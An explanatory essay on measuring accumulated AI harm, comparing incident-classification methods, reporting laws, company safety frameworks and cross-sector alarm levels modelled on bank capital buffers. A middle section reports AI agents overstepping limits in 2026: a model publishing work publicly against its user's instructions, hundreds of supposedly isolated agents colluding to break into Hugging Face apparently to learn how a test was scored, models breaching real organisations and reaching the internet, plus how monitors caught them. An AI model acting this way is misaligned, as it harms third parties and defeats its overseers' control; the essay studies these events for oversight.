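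Mengesha and colleagues start from a question instead of a database. Each question has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. They fit the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" To fill in these parts, an analyst must decide, for instance, whether to count cases in which the person was an adult or survived.

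The analyst then estimates both the harm and the exposure in two periods, usually consecutive years, and grades the evidence:

- Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources. An incident database can supply a minimum for the harm, but rarely the estimate itself.
- Tier 3 is a range from experts, for cases where no public figures support even a rough estimate.
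- Tier 4 is abstention. It applies when the experts can't agree, or when their range spans more than a factor of 100.

If the evidence is good enough, two trends determine the classification.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

"Concentrating" describes a harm that reaches fewer people but is worse for those it reaches, so it calls for targeted protection. If the analyst can't establish one of the trends, the question is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues count this as a finding because it shows which data are missing.

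Each classification also gets a probability. The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor u for each estimate, so that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and counts how often each classification comes up. A final step moves some of the probability to "unclassifiable" if the direction of a trend differs between draws.

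### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example compares the number of conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which an American user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

The incident databases were almost no help in estimating the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the increase came from two entries that described a general pattern rather than a single event, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

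Mengesha and colleagues therefore built a Tier 2 estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to estimates of American users of all the main chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate the share of undesired responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

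| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| With an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The classification is "mitigating", with a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The label could easily mislead, because the estimated number of harmful conversations grew by about 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues say that readers should never interpret the label without the totals.

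The totals are rough estimates. OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also assumed that users of other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT's, although companion chatbots attract more teenagers and tend to agree with the user. If these errors stayed about the same from year to year, the direction of the trend is more reliable than the totals.

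Yearly totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. A rough calculation from the paper's inputs gives about 600,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 but only about 130,000 in December, close to the figure for January 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots. On these estimates, harm grew for a year and a half, then fell sharply when the models changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period. This seriously limits its use for early warning, since a warning would have been most useful in the spring of 2025.

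The probabilities depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which the researchers describe as rough estimates. With their factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the probability of "mitigating" is 58.6%. Changing the harm factor to 3 lowers it to about 39%, and changing it to 1.5 raises it to about 79%. The method also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesired responses. An error in the number of users would therefore change both estimates by the same proportion and leave the harm per conversation unchanged. Given these problems, 58.6% is too precise and is best read as "probably".

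### How the two methods compare

Simon Mylius, Peter Slattery and Sean McGregor worked on both studies, so the methods are not independent. They still produce different results for similar harms.

| | Abraham and colleagues | Mengesha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they follow | One type of incident, month by month | One precise question, usually one year against the next |
| Role of incident databases | The main source | Context and a minimum |
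| Role of experts | They decide the phase | They give a range if there are no usable data |
| Driverless cars | Rapid expansion (February 2025) | Mitigating, 91% (2024 to 2025) |
| Deepfakes | Endemic and unmitigated | Unclassifiable (investment scams only) |

For driverless cars, the second method is more convincing because it has better data. Federal crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated miles rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage depends on a guess about Waymo's market share, but the crash rate still falls at either end of the range that Mengesha and colleagues considered.

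The "rapid expansion" classification, by contrast, was based on a short-term rise in incidents, which never exceeded four a month. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to more cars on the road, but they define the phase as one in which incidents grow faster than use.

Two analyses of deepfakes handled missing data on exposure differently. Mengesha and colleagues found that complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and that about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. They declined to classify the trend because they couldn't establish how many people the scammers had approached. Abraham and colleagues also lacked exposure data, but they used GitHub stars as a substitute and reached an answer. A regulator who needs to act on the result would be better off knowing that the exposure is unknown.

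Abstaining can leave the more relevant questions unanswered. Mengesha and colleagues work through five questions, and the three they cannot classify concern deepfake scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition. These resemble the manipulation, insecurity and surveillance in Kasirzadeh's scenario more closely than driverless cars do. Exposure is hardest to measure for deliberate harm, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported.

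Both methods rely on experts, and neither study tests whether experts judge correctly. The phase method relies on them more, because a panel always makes the final decision, and the headlines that distort the database may also influence the panel. The question method consults experts only at Tier 3, but its uncertainty factors always depend on the analyst's own judgement. A fair test would give several panels the database entries for driverless cars without the state's collision reports, ask them to name the phases, and compare their answers with the reports. The panelists should not already know what happened, which may be difficult to arrange.

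Both methods count new harms but don't measure recovery, even though the load also depends on how long each harm lasts. They also don't combine different types of harm, so a society could have twenty "mitigating" trends while its total load grows every year.

### What reporting laws add, and what they leave out

Mandatory reporting made the driverless-car results far more reliable than the rest. New reporting laws could help elsewhere, but the other existing laws cover much rarer events.

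| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies responsible for high-risk systems, and providers of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health or property, breaches of fundamental rights, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For high-risk systems, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
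| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | Death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same incidents as in California | Not compared here |

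A change that took effect on July 27 also delayed the European duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Few reports about these systems are likely before then.

Most of these definitions cover a harm only if it is severe on its own. None would cover worthless bug reports or slightly too agreeable chatbots, however many there were. In effect, each law sets an alarm level for single events, so it misses harm that accumulates across many minor ones. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers want all incidents to be reportable because some harms look insignificant in isolation but become severe in aggregate. That would create more reports to read, although a regulator could count minor incidents without reviewing each one.

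The laws can also fail to cover dramatic events. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and the state senator Scott Wiener calls the narrower approach a mistake. OpenAI wants California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

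Outsiders may learn little even from the incidents that companies report. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in the California or New York law to disclose reports publicly. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and no rule requires those authorities to combine or publish them. Researchers may therefore have to keep relying on the news while governments hold better information.

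The European Commission's draft reporting form could be valuable for measuring load because it asks when an incident started, was detected and ended. With those dates, an analyst could calculate how long harms last and whether that time is growing. Measuring recovery requires the date when people stopped suffering the effects, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form doesn't define the end of an incident, which could instead mean the day the company fixed the system.

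Abraham and colleagues propose extending European reporting to all types of incidents, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. This would help most if companies also had to report how much people use their systems, as California requires for driverless cars. Such a law would first cause a sharp rise in recorded incidents, because more people would be reporting them. To distinguish that rise from a real increase in incidents, researchers would need the news-based databases to keep running unchanged for a few years alongside the new records.

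## Alarm levels inside AI companies

AI companies can test a model before the public uses it and record what it does, so they don't have to wait for news reports. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on when they will add safeguards or stop. Most of these policies concern what a single model can do, so they suit the decisive hypothesis about catastrophe better than the accumulative one.

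### Capability thresholds and earlier alerts

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. It is an alarm level because the developer chooses it and crossing it does not itself tip a system into a different state. OpenAI calls its highest level "Critical", but the name does not refer to a critical threshold in a complex system.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a rule should work. A "key risk indicator" measures how dangerous a model could be, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a set value too, and if it can't, the company pauses. For example, a company might decide that once a model can complete half of a set of test attacks, its filters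 must stop 99% of attempts at misuse.

Ability can rise between two tests, and safeguards take time to build, so a developer also needs an alert level some way below the threshold. Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations are tests with an alert level of this kind, meant to sound before a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. The margin has to grow with the speed of progress:

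margin = monthly rise in ability × (months between tests + months needed to add safeguards)

Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, a model's score rises by 4 points a month, tests take place every three months and safeguards take two months to put in place. The score could rise by 20 points in those five months, so the alert should be set at 60. If the score starts to rise by 8 points a month, the alert should be set at 40. A company that left it at 60 could see a score of 59 in one test and 83 in the next, and would learn on the same day that the model had passed both the alert and the threshold.

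Few frameworks include the numbers needed for this calculation. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies at 10% or less for stating how often they would test. Anthropic had committed to testing at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power, and the South Korean company Naver to testing every three months or whenever performance grew sixfold. Google DeepMind said only that its critical levels guard against a "heightened risk of severe harm", without defining the terms, which makes it hard to judge how large the margin should be.

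### How much warning OpenAI's cyber levels gave

OpenAI has two levels for each kind of risk. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

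In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On August 7, after a few days of tests on a model called Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level. *Safety overview* (2026) records that OpenAI released the model two days later.

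The High level therefore came about six months before the August announcement, but it triggered only its own safeguards, and little of that time seems to have gone into preparing for Critical. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse with each release, but its framework described in detail how to protect a High model from theft and not how to protect a Critical one, as Stelling and colleagues had noted. On August 18 the company was still defining and introducing stronger security requirements for its research, and many projects remained paused. Its largest training run did not restart until August 28.

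The August alarm left almost no margin, because Astra already existed and had probably passed the level that OpenAI could not yet rule out. OpenAI did not extend its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools until August 7. Acting on a suspicion was still much better than waiting for proof, since it brought the first restrictions forward by more than three weeks. This means setting the alarm at a lower probability of danger, as the cost rule for alarms recommends when a miss would be very harmful.

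The dates don't show exactly how fast ability rose, because they also depend on when OpenAI ran its tests. The February label was precautionary, so a model may not have reached High until later, in which case the rise to Critical was even faster. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the test couldn't show how far Astra's ability exceeded its hardest tasks. OpenAI thought some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 recent flaws. An early alert requires having such a test ready in advance, with tasks that current models still fail.

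Outsiders also struggle to check whether the safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is only one of several layers of protection, so the other 8.5% would not all lead to attacks. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a meaningful numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to bypass them may succeed, so outsiders have no threshold to compare Astra's result with.

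### What the frameworks monitor

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave initial scores for most criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

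The scores for monitoring show where companies direct their attention.

| What a company could monitor | Highest score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Models' abilities, at stated intervals | Anthropic, 100% | 7 of 12 |
| Whether safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | 6 of 12 |
| New kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | 9 of 12 |
| Risk factors other than the model's abilities | Google DeepMind, 50% | 10 of 12 |

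The last row matters most for harm that accumulates. A model whose abilities never change can still become more dangerous if attackers grow more skilled or if hospitals and banks grow weaker. Google DeepMind scored 50% for considering information such as its own progress in speeding up AI research, and Meta scored 25% for noting that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. Neither factor measures how much more harm society could absorb.

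The assessment covers what companies wrote rather than what they do, and a company could score well for a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and Anthropic replaced the policy that was assessed in February 2026. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. The low scores for monitoring are more reliable because nearly every company received them and anyone can check them against the documents.

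Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version, published in August 2025. The company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The researchers recommend that companies explain such changes, since outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a weaker promise.

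### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions several times. On one occasion it published its work on a public website, although its user had told it to post the results only on the workplace messaging service Slack.

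In July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

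After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests were misconfigured and the models had breached three organisations. In September, an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training, although the company had meant to block its access.

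| Event | When it happened | When the company detected it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Before July | During monitored internal use | July 20 |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | Apparently in late July | July 30 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, through Hugging Face |
| OpenAI model on the internet | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | By September 25 |

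Detection became much faster. Anthropic's first break-in may have gone unnoticed for more than three months, and OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, after the victim had announced it. In September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it sounded, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

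OpenAI also replayed the record of the July attack through its new monitoring system. The alarm sounded about 30 minutes after the agents left their confined environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system because of that attack, so the replay has the weakness that Boettiger and Hastings found in tests on past collapses. It doesn't show how the system handles unfamiliar events or how often it raises false alarms. In a similar replay of the long-running model's behaviour, the new monitor missed only actions that OpenAI judged low-severity. That result is less reassuring if the concern is many small events rather than one large one.

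The series doesn't show that agents were becoming more dangerous, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents carried out, and the companies were looking harder for problems after July. The count is also uncertain, since the Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident or 700. At least two of the four cases share a cause, because both companies gave skilled agents hacking tasks in test environments that failed to contain them. The log may therefore partly record one problem more than once, in which case fixing that problem would prevent several future entries.

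### Whether anyone kept a running total

The companies paused some of their work after each incident they disclosed. OpenAI suspended internal use of its long-running model, then restored limited access some weeks before it published its account. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused a form of reward-based training for two weeks for models it meant to release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the September event, it halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese news site IT之家. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*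 (August 2026).

Some of these decisions drew on more than one event. OpenAI said it suspended the long-running model because of "incidents like these", and it attributed the August slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. In its report, OpenAI attributed the September pause to the event of September 20, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. None of these accounts mentions a running total, or a number of incidents that would trigger a pause, so the companies seem to have used their judgement each time.

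The published rules also treat each alert separately. Under the rule OpenAI described in August, its most serious kind of alert goes straight to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule for a single dangerous event, because it sets a deadline and makes pausing the default. But it doesn't take earlier alerts into account, so staff could explain away fifty alerts as minor and the rule would treat the next one no differently.

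The scale of harm in OpenAI's policies can also miss damage that accumulates over many smaller incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A hundred incidents that each did $20 million in damage would add up to $2 billion, but none would come near the $1 billion level.

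OpenAI has recognised the same problem on a smaller scale. In its account of the long-running model, it explains that each step in a task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company therefore built a monitor that follows an entire session instead of judging separate actions. It could extend this across sessions by keeping a running total of minor events.

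A company could set a simple alarm level without much difficulty. Suppose it normally averages one minor unauthorised action a quarter, and decides in advance to hold a formal review after any quarter with four or more. If the events are independent, chance alone would trigger a review in about 2% of quarters. If the true rate tripled, about 35% of quarters would trigger one, and the average wait for a review would be nearly three quarters. The company would first have to define what counts as an incident. It would also have to report how much its agents are used in total, so that outsiders could tell whether a rise in incidents came from riskier agents or from heavier use.

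The rules have changed again since then. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet, and it has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. IT之家 reports that a central control can, within 35 seconds, stop research models from producing further output.

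The advantage of a review before each stage over an alarm is that work stops unless somebody approves it, rather than continuing until something goes wrong. Reviewers can also notice a gradual build-up of problems, provided they see every incident since the last review, including minor ones.

### Leading indicators for a fleet of agents

A running total still counts harm only after it has happened. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) looked for an indicator that changes earlier. They simulated three invented hospitals that add AI agents every month for tasks such as scheduling and checking medication. The small hospital started with 4 agents, the medium one with 10 and the large one with 22. Among other risks, each agent had a 5% chance per month of losing the person responsible for it and about an 8% chance of drifting from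 its approved behaviour. The researchers chose these rates themselves because no real data existed.

They ran each version 1,000 times over six months. In hospitals with no oversight of the agents, they then compared two indicators with the incident rate one month later.

| Hospital | Ownerless agents and next month's incidents | Drifting agents and next month's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | About 0.42 | About 0.43 |
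| Medium | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Large | About −0.47 | About −0.48 |

A correlation of 0.60 means the indicator accounts for about 36% of the variation in next month's incident rate, so it would be a useful but imperfect warning. In the large hospital the relationship reverses, so an alarm based on ownerless agents would tend to sound before months with lower incident rates. Prakash and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which the incident rate levels off while the share of ownerless agents keeps rising. They conclude that the indicators would need to be calibrated separately for fleets of different sizes.

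Even the positive results may reflect measures rising over the same months more than prediction. Each run has six monthly readings, which give only five pairs of consecutive months. Without oversight, the share of ownerless agents tends to rise throughout, so it will correlate with anything else that rises over the same period. Analysts of critical slowing down remove such trends first, but the paper doesn't describe doing so. In the model as described, an agent's chance of causing an incident depends on how critical its task is and how much patient data it handles, not on whether it has lost its owner.

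The reversal could also mislead a hospital about its load, because the simulation measures incidents per agent. The large hospital's fleet grows from 22 to about 40 agents, so if incidents per agent fell by a fifth over that time, total incidents would still rise by about 45%.

A simulation like this can show that an alarm level that works for one fleet may fail for another, even when the same rules govern both, but not how often real agents lose their owners or whether that matters. A hospital could find out quite easily by recording each agent's owner every month and comparing agents with and without owners within the same month, which would remove the shared trend.

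### Discretion or fixed triggers

Developers have reasons to keep some discretion. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, long before its models had abilities at these levels, and has since begun to rewrite it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rule that required action only once a model had definitely reached Critical would have let OpenAI wait until September. Precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, and unnecessary pauses delay research, including safety research.

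Competition is a weaker reason. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's older policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. That may be true of each company separately, but if every company reasons this way, safeguards weaken at every company while each decision looks harmless. Vredenburgh found the same difficulty in applying the precautionary principle to one deployment at a time.

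Critics want commitments that outsiders can check. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, asked for open external audits and for companies to share their incident records. It also called the High level in cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high, and found it unclear how much assurance the safeguard rules require. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the company's safety advisory group, although the board can reverse their decisions. California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but this gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are easy to comply with.

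Judgement also makes a company's behaviour hard to predict. In August, when OpenAI had paused training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of that month, Anthropic had announced its own pauses. Both companies may have been right about their own systems, but outsiders could not have used a published rule to predict which of them would stop, or when.

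A company could combine fixed triggers with discretion by promising to stop at a stated level while remaining free to stop earlier, as OpenAI did with Astra. Continuing past that level would require approval from somebody outside the company, with the reasons made public. OpenAI has already moved some way towards fixed triggers. In guidelines of September 29, it recommended that developers set levels that block further training and that serious alerts pause a run automatically, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported. A trigger for the number of minor incidents could work the same way, and a company could start with a high number and lower it once it knew how many to expect.

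## Adding up risk across sectors

An AI company can keep a running total of what its own agents do wrong, but nobody keeps one for a whole society. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each watch one sector and share data with the others about emerging patterns of risk. She compares them to financial regulators who track systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system brings down the rest. Like those regulators, the oversight bodies would need a way to detect when accumulated disruptions are approaching a critical threshold. She would complement the network with central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons.

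Such a network could be useful even if it never found a threshold. Kasirzadeh worries that the people who study bias or privacy rarely work with those who study catastrophes, so risks can build up unnoticed. A health regulator and a banking regulator who shared information might learn that their sectors rely on the same language model.

Some sectors would be hard to include. Kasirzadeh's analysis focuses on the economic, political and military subsystems, but armed forces are unlikely to share data on their weaknesses, and a government body that measures trust in the government has a conflict of interest. The network would probably have to start with banks, hospitals and power companies, which already have regulators.

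### What it takes to combine sectors

Hospitals measure a backlog in patients and banks measure reserves in money, so the bodies combining these readings would need a common unit. They could express each reading in standard deviations from its normal level, as control charts do. But an unusual number of power cuts may do far more harm than an equally unusual number of cancelled appointments, and a sector whose readings have always varied widely would rarely get a high score.

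Suppose the bodies nevertheless agree on a stress score from 0 to 10 and count a sector as under stress at 5 or above. In this invented example, three reasonable ways of combining the scores give different answers about which situation is worst.

| | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Banks | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Hospitals | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| News media | 1 | 5 | 4 |
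| Sum | 12 | 15 | **22** |
| Maximum | **9** | 5 | 7 |
| Sectors under stress | 1 | **3** | 2 |

The right way to measure total risk depends on how disruptions in different sectors combine, which nobody has established for a whole society. Adding the sectors' risks makes sense if disruptions add up, and taking the highest makes sense if one failed sector can bring down the rest. Counting the struggling sectors makes sense if society can help one of them but not three.

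Weights can change the ranking again. If power counts four times as much as each other sector, because all the others need electricity, the sum rises to 39 in situation A and 34 in situation C, so A becomes the worst. Somebody has to choose that weight, and a sector's regulator may have reasons to argue for a higher or lower one.

The bodies also need a rule against double counting. One failure at a cloud-computing company could appear in the records of banks, hospitals and newspapers, and a simple total would count it as three disruptions. Deleting two entries would hide that the failure reached three sectors. A better rule would be to give the failure a single identifier and list its effects in each sector under it.

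Finally, the bodies need to know how strongly the sectors depend on one another. If four scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 2. With normally distributed scores, the sum would be more than 6 above its usual level in about one month in 740. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum rises to 3.2, and this would happen in about one month in 35. Monitors who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate how often such months occur by a factor of about twenty.

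### How the credit-to-GDP gap works

Financial regulators already summarize a whole economy's borrowing in one number with published alarm levels. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, created the countercyclical capital buffer, a capital requirement that regulators raise during a lending boom and release in a crisis so that banks can take losses and still lend. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The buffer normally ranges from 0 to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

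The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) bases the decision on two quantities:

- ratio = credit to households and non-financial businesses ÷ GDP × 100
- gap = ratio − its long-term trend

The same debt can also be counted twice when a financial firm turns loans into securities and a bank buys them. Under the guidance, authorities should count it only once.

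The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which finds the curve that minimises

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

A larger λ makes the curve smoother. Economists usually set it to 1,600 for quarterly data on ordinary business cycles, but the Basel Committee uses 400,000 because credit booms last longer. The calculation for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, so it avoids the weakness of the deepfake model, whose curve relied on later data.

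The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and 2.5% from a gap of 10. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the formula for the range in between:

buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

In the third quarter of 2004, for example, British credit was 125.4% of GDP, 2.8 points above its trend of 122.6%. A gap of that size gives a buffer of 0.25%. The gap reached 10 points in the third quarter of 2006, one year before the date the Basel Committee gives for the start of the British crisis. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, so a full buffer announced that quarter might have taken effect just as the crisis began.

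The formula is only a guide. Regulators can set a different buffer, but they have to explain publicly why.

### Choosing 2 and 10 points

The Basel Committee wanted the gap to pass the lower level at least two to three years before a crisis, so that banks had time to raise capital, but to stay below it in normal times. It wanted the upper level to be low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. It examined the gap before 24 past banking crises. The following results are counted from the average gap in each year.

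| Type of crisis | Number | Gap above 2 in the third year before | Gap above 2 in the last year before | Gap above 10 in the last year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Other, with domestic causes | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Caused by exposure to other countries | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

This is a much better record than the indicators of slower recovery had for beehives and lakes. It makes the gap look more reliable than it is, because the Basel Committee chose the levels using the same crises. But the Committee also examined calm years, which makes the result less vulnerable to the prosecutor's fallacy than a study of collapses alone. Those years contain some false alarms. For example, Australia's gap averaged more than 10 points in every year from 2004 to 2007, and the guidance lists no Australian banking crisis in that period.

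The crises caused by exposure to other countries matter most for a network of AI monitors. In the year before Germany's 2007 crisis, the country's gap averaged −11 points, which means lending was far below its trend. The trouble came from abroad. A body that watched only hospitals could likewise miss a danger building up at their software suppliers.

Bank regulators have a partial solution. Each bank's buffer is a weighted average of the buffers in the countries where it lends, so a bank with 60% of its loans in a country with no buffer and 40% in a country with the full 2.5% must hold 1%. A hospital's alarm could similarly include the condition of its main suppliers, weighted by how much the hospital relies on them.

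The gap is a poor guide to when a crisis is over. In Britain it kept rising after the crisis began and reached 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling. A regulator who followed the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum when banks needed to use it. The Basel Committee therefore recommends releasing the buffer promptly on other evidence of stress. AI monitors would also need a separate rule for ending an alarm.

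Another criticism is that the gap measured at the time may later change. If statisticians raised Britain's GDP for the third quarter of 2004 by 1% and the trend hardly moved, the gap would fall from 2.8 to about 1.6 points, and the suggested buffer would disappear. The trend is least certain at the latest date, because nobody knows yet whether a rise in credit is a boom or a lasting change. The Basel Committee considers data revisions manageable because the guide is only a starting point. That is reasonable for a buffer that regulators can adjust every quarter, but a false reading would do more damage if it shut down a hospital's software.

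*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements, accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit, including doubts about its record in emerging economies, but defends it as a robust single indicator. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that in a sample of EU countries the gap was not always the best guide to the loan losses that banks need to cover. Some authorities now also aim to keep the buffer above zero in ordinary times, which gives banks some protection even if no warning comes. The Basel Committee reviewed this practice in November 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024).

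### What AI monitoring lacks

| | Credit-to-GDP gap | AI monitoring across sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Money, as a share of GDP | None agreed |
| Records | Quarterly, from 1963 in Britain | Mainly news reports, with uneven coverage |
| Past collapses to learn from | 24 in the Basel Committee's sample | None |
| Response | Capital, which absorbs losses from almost any cause | Different in every sector |
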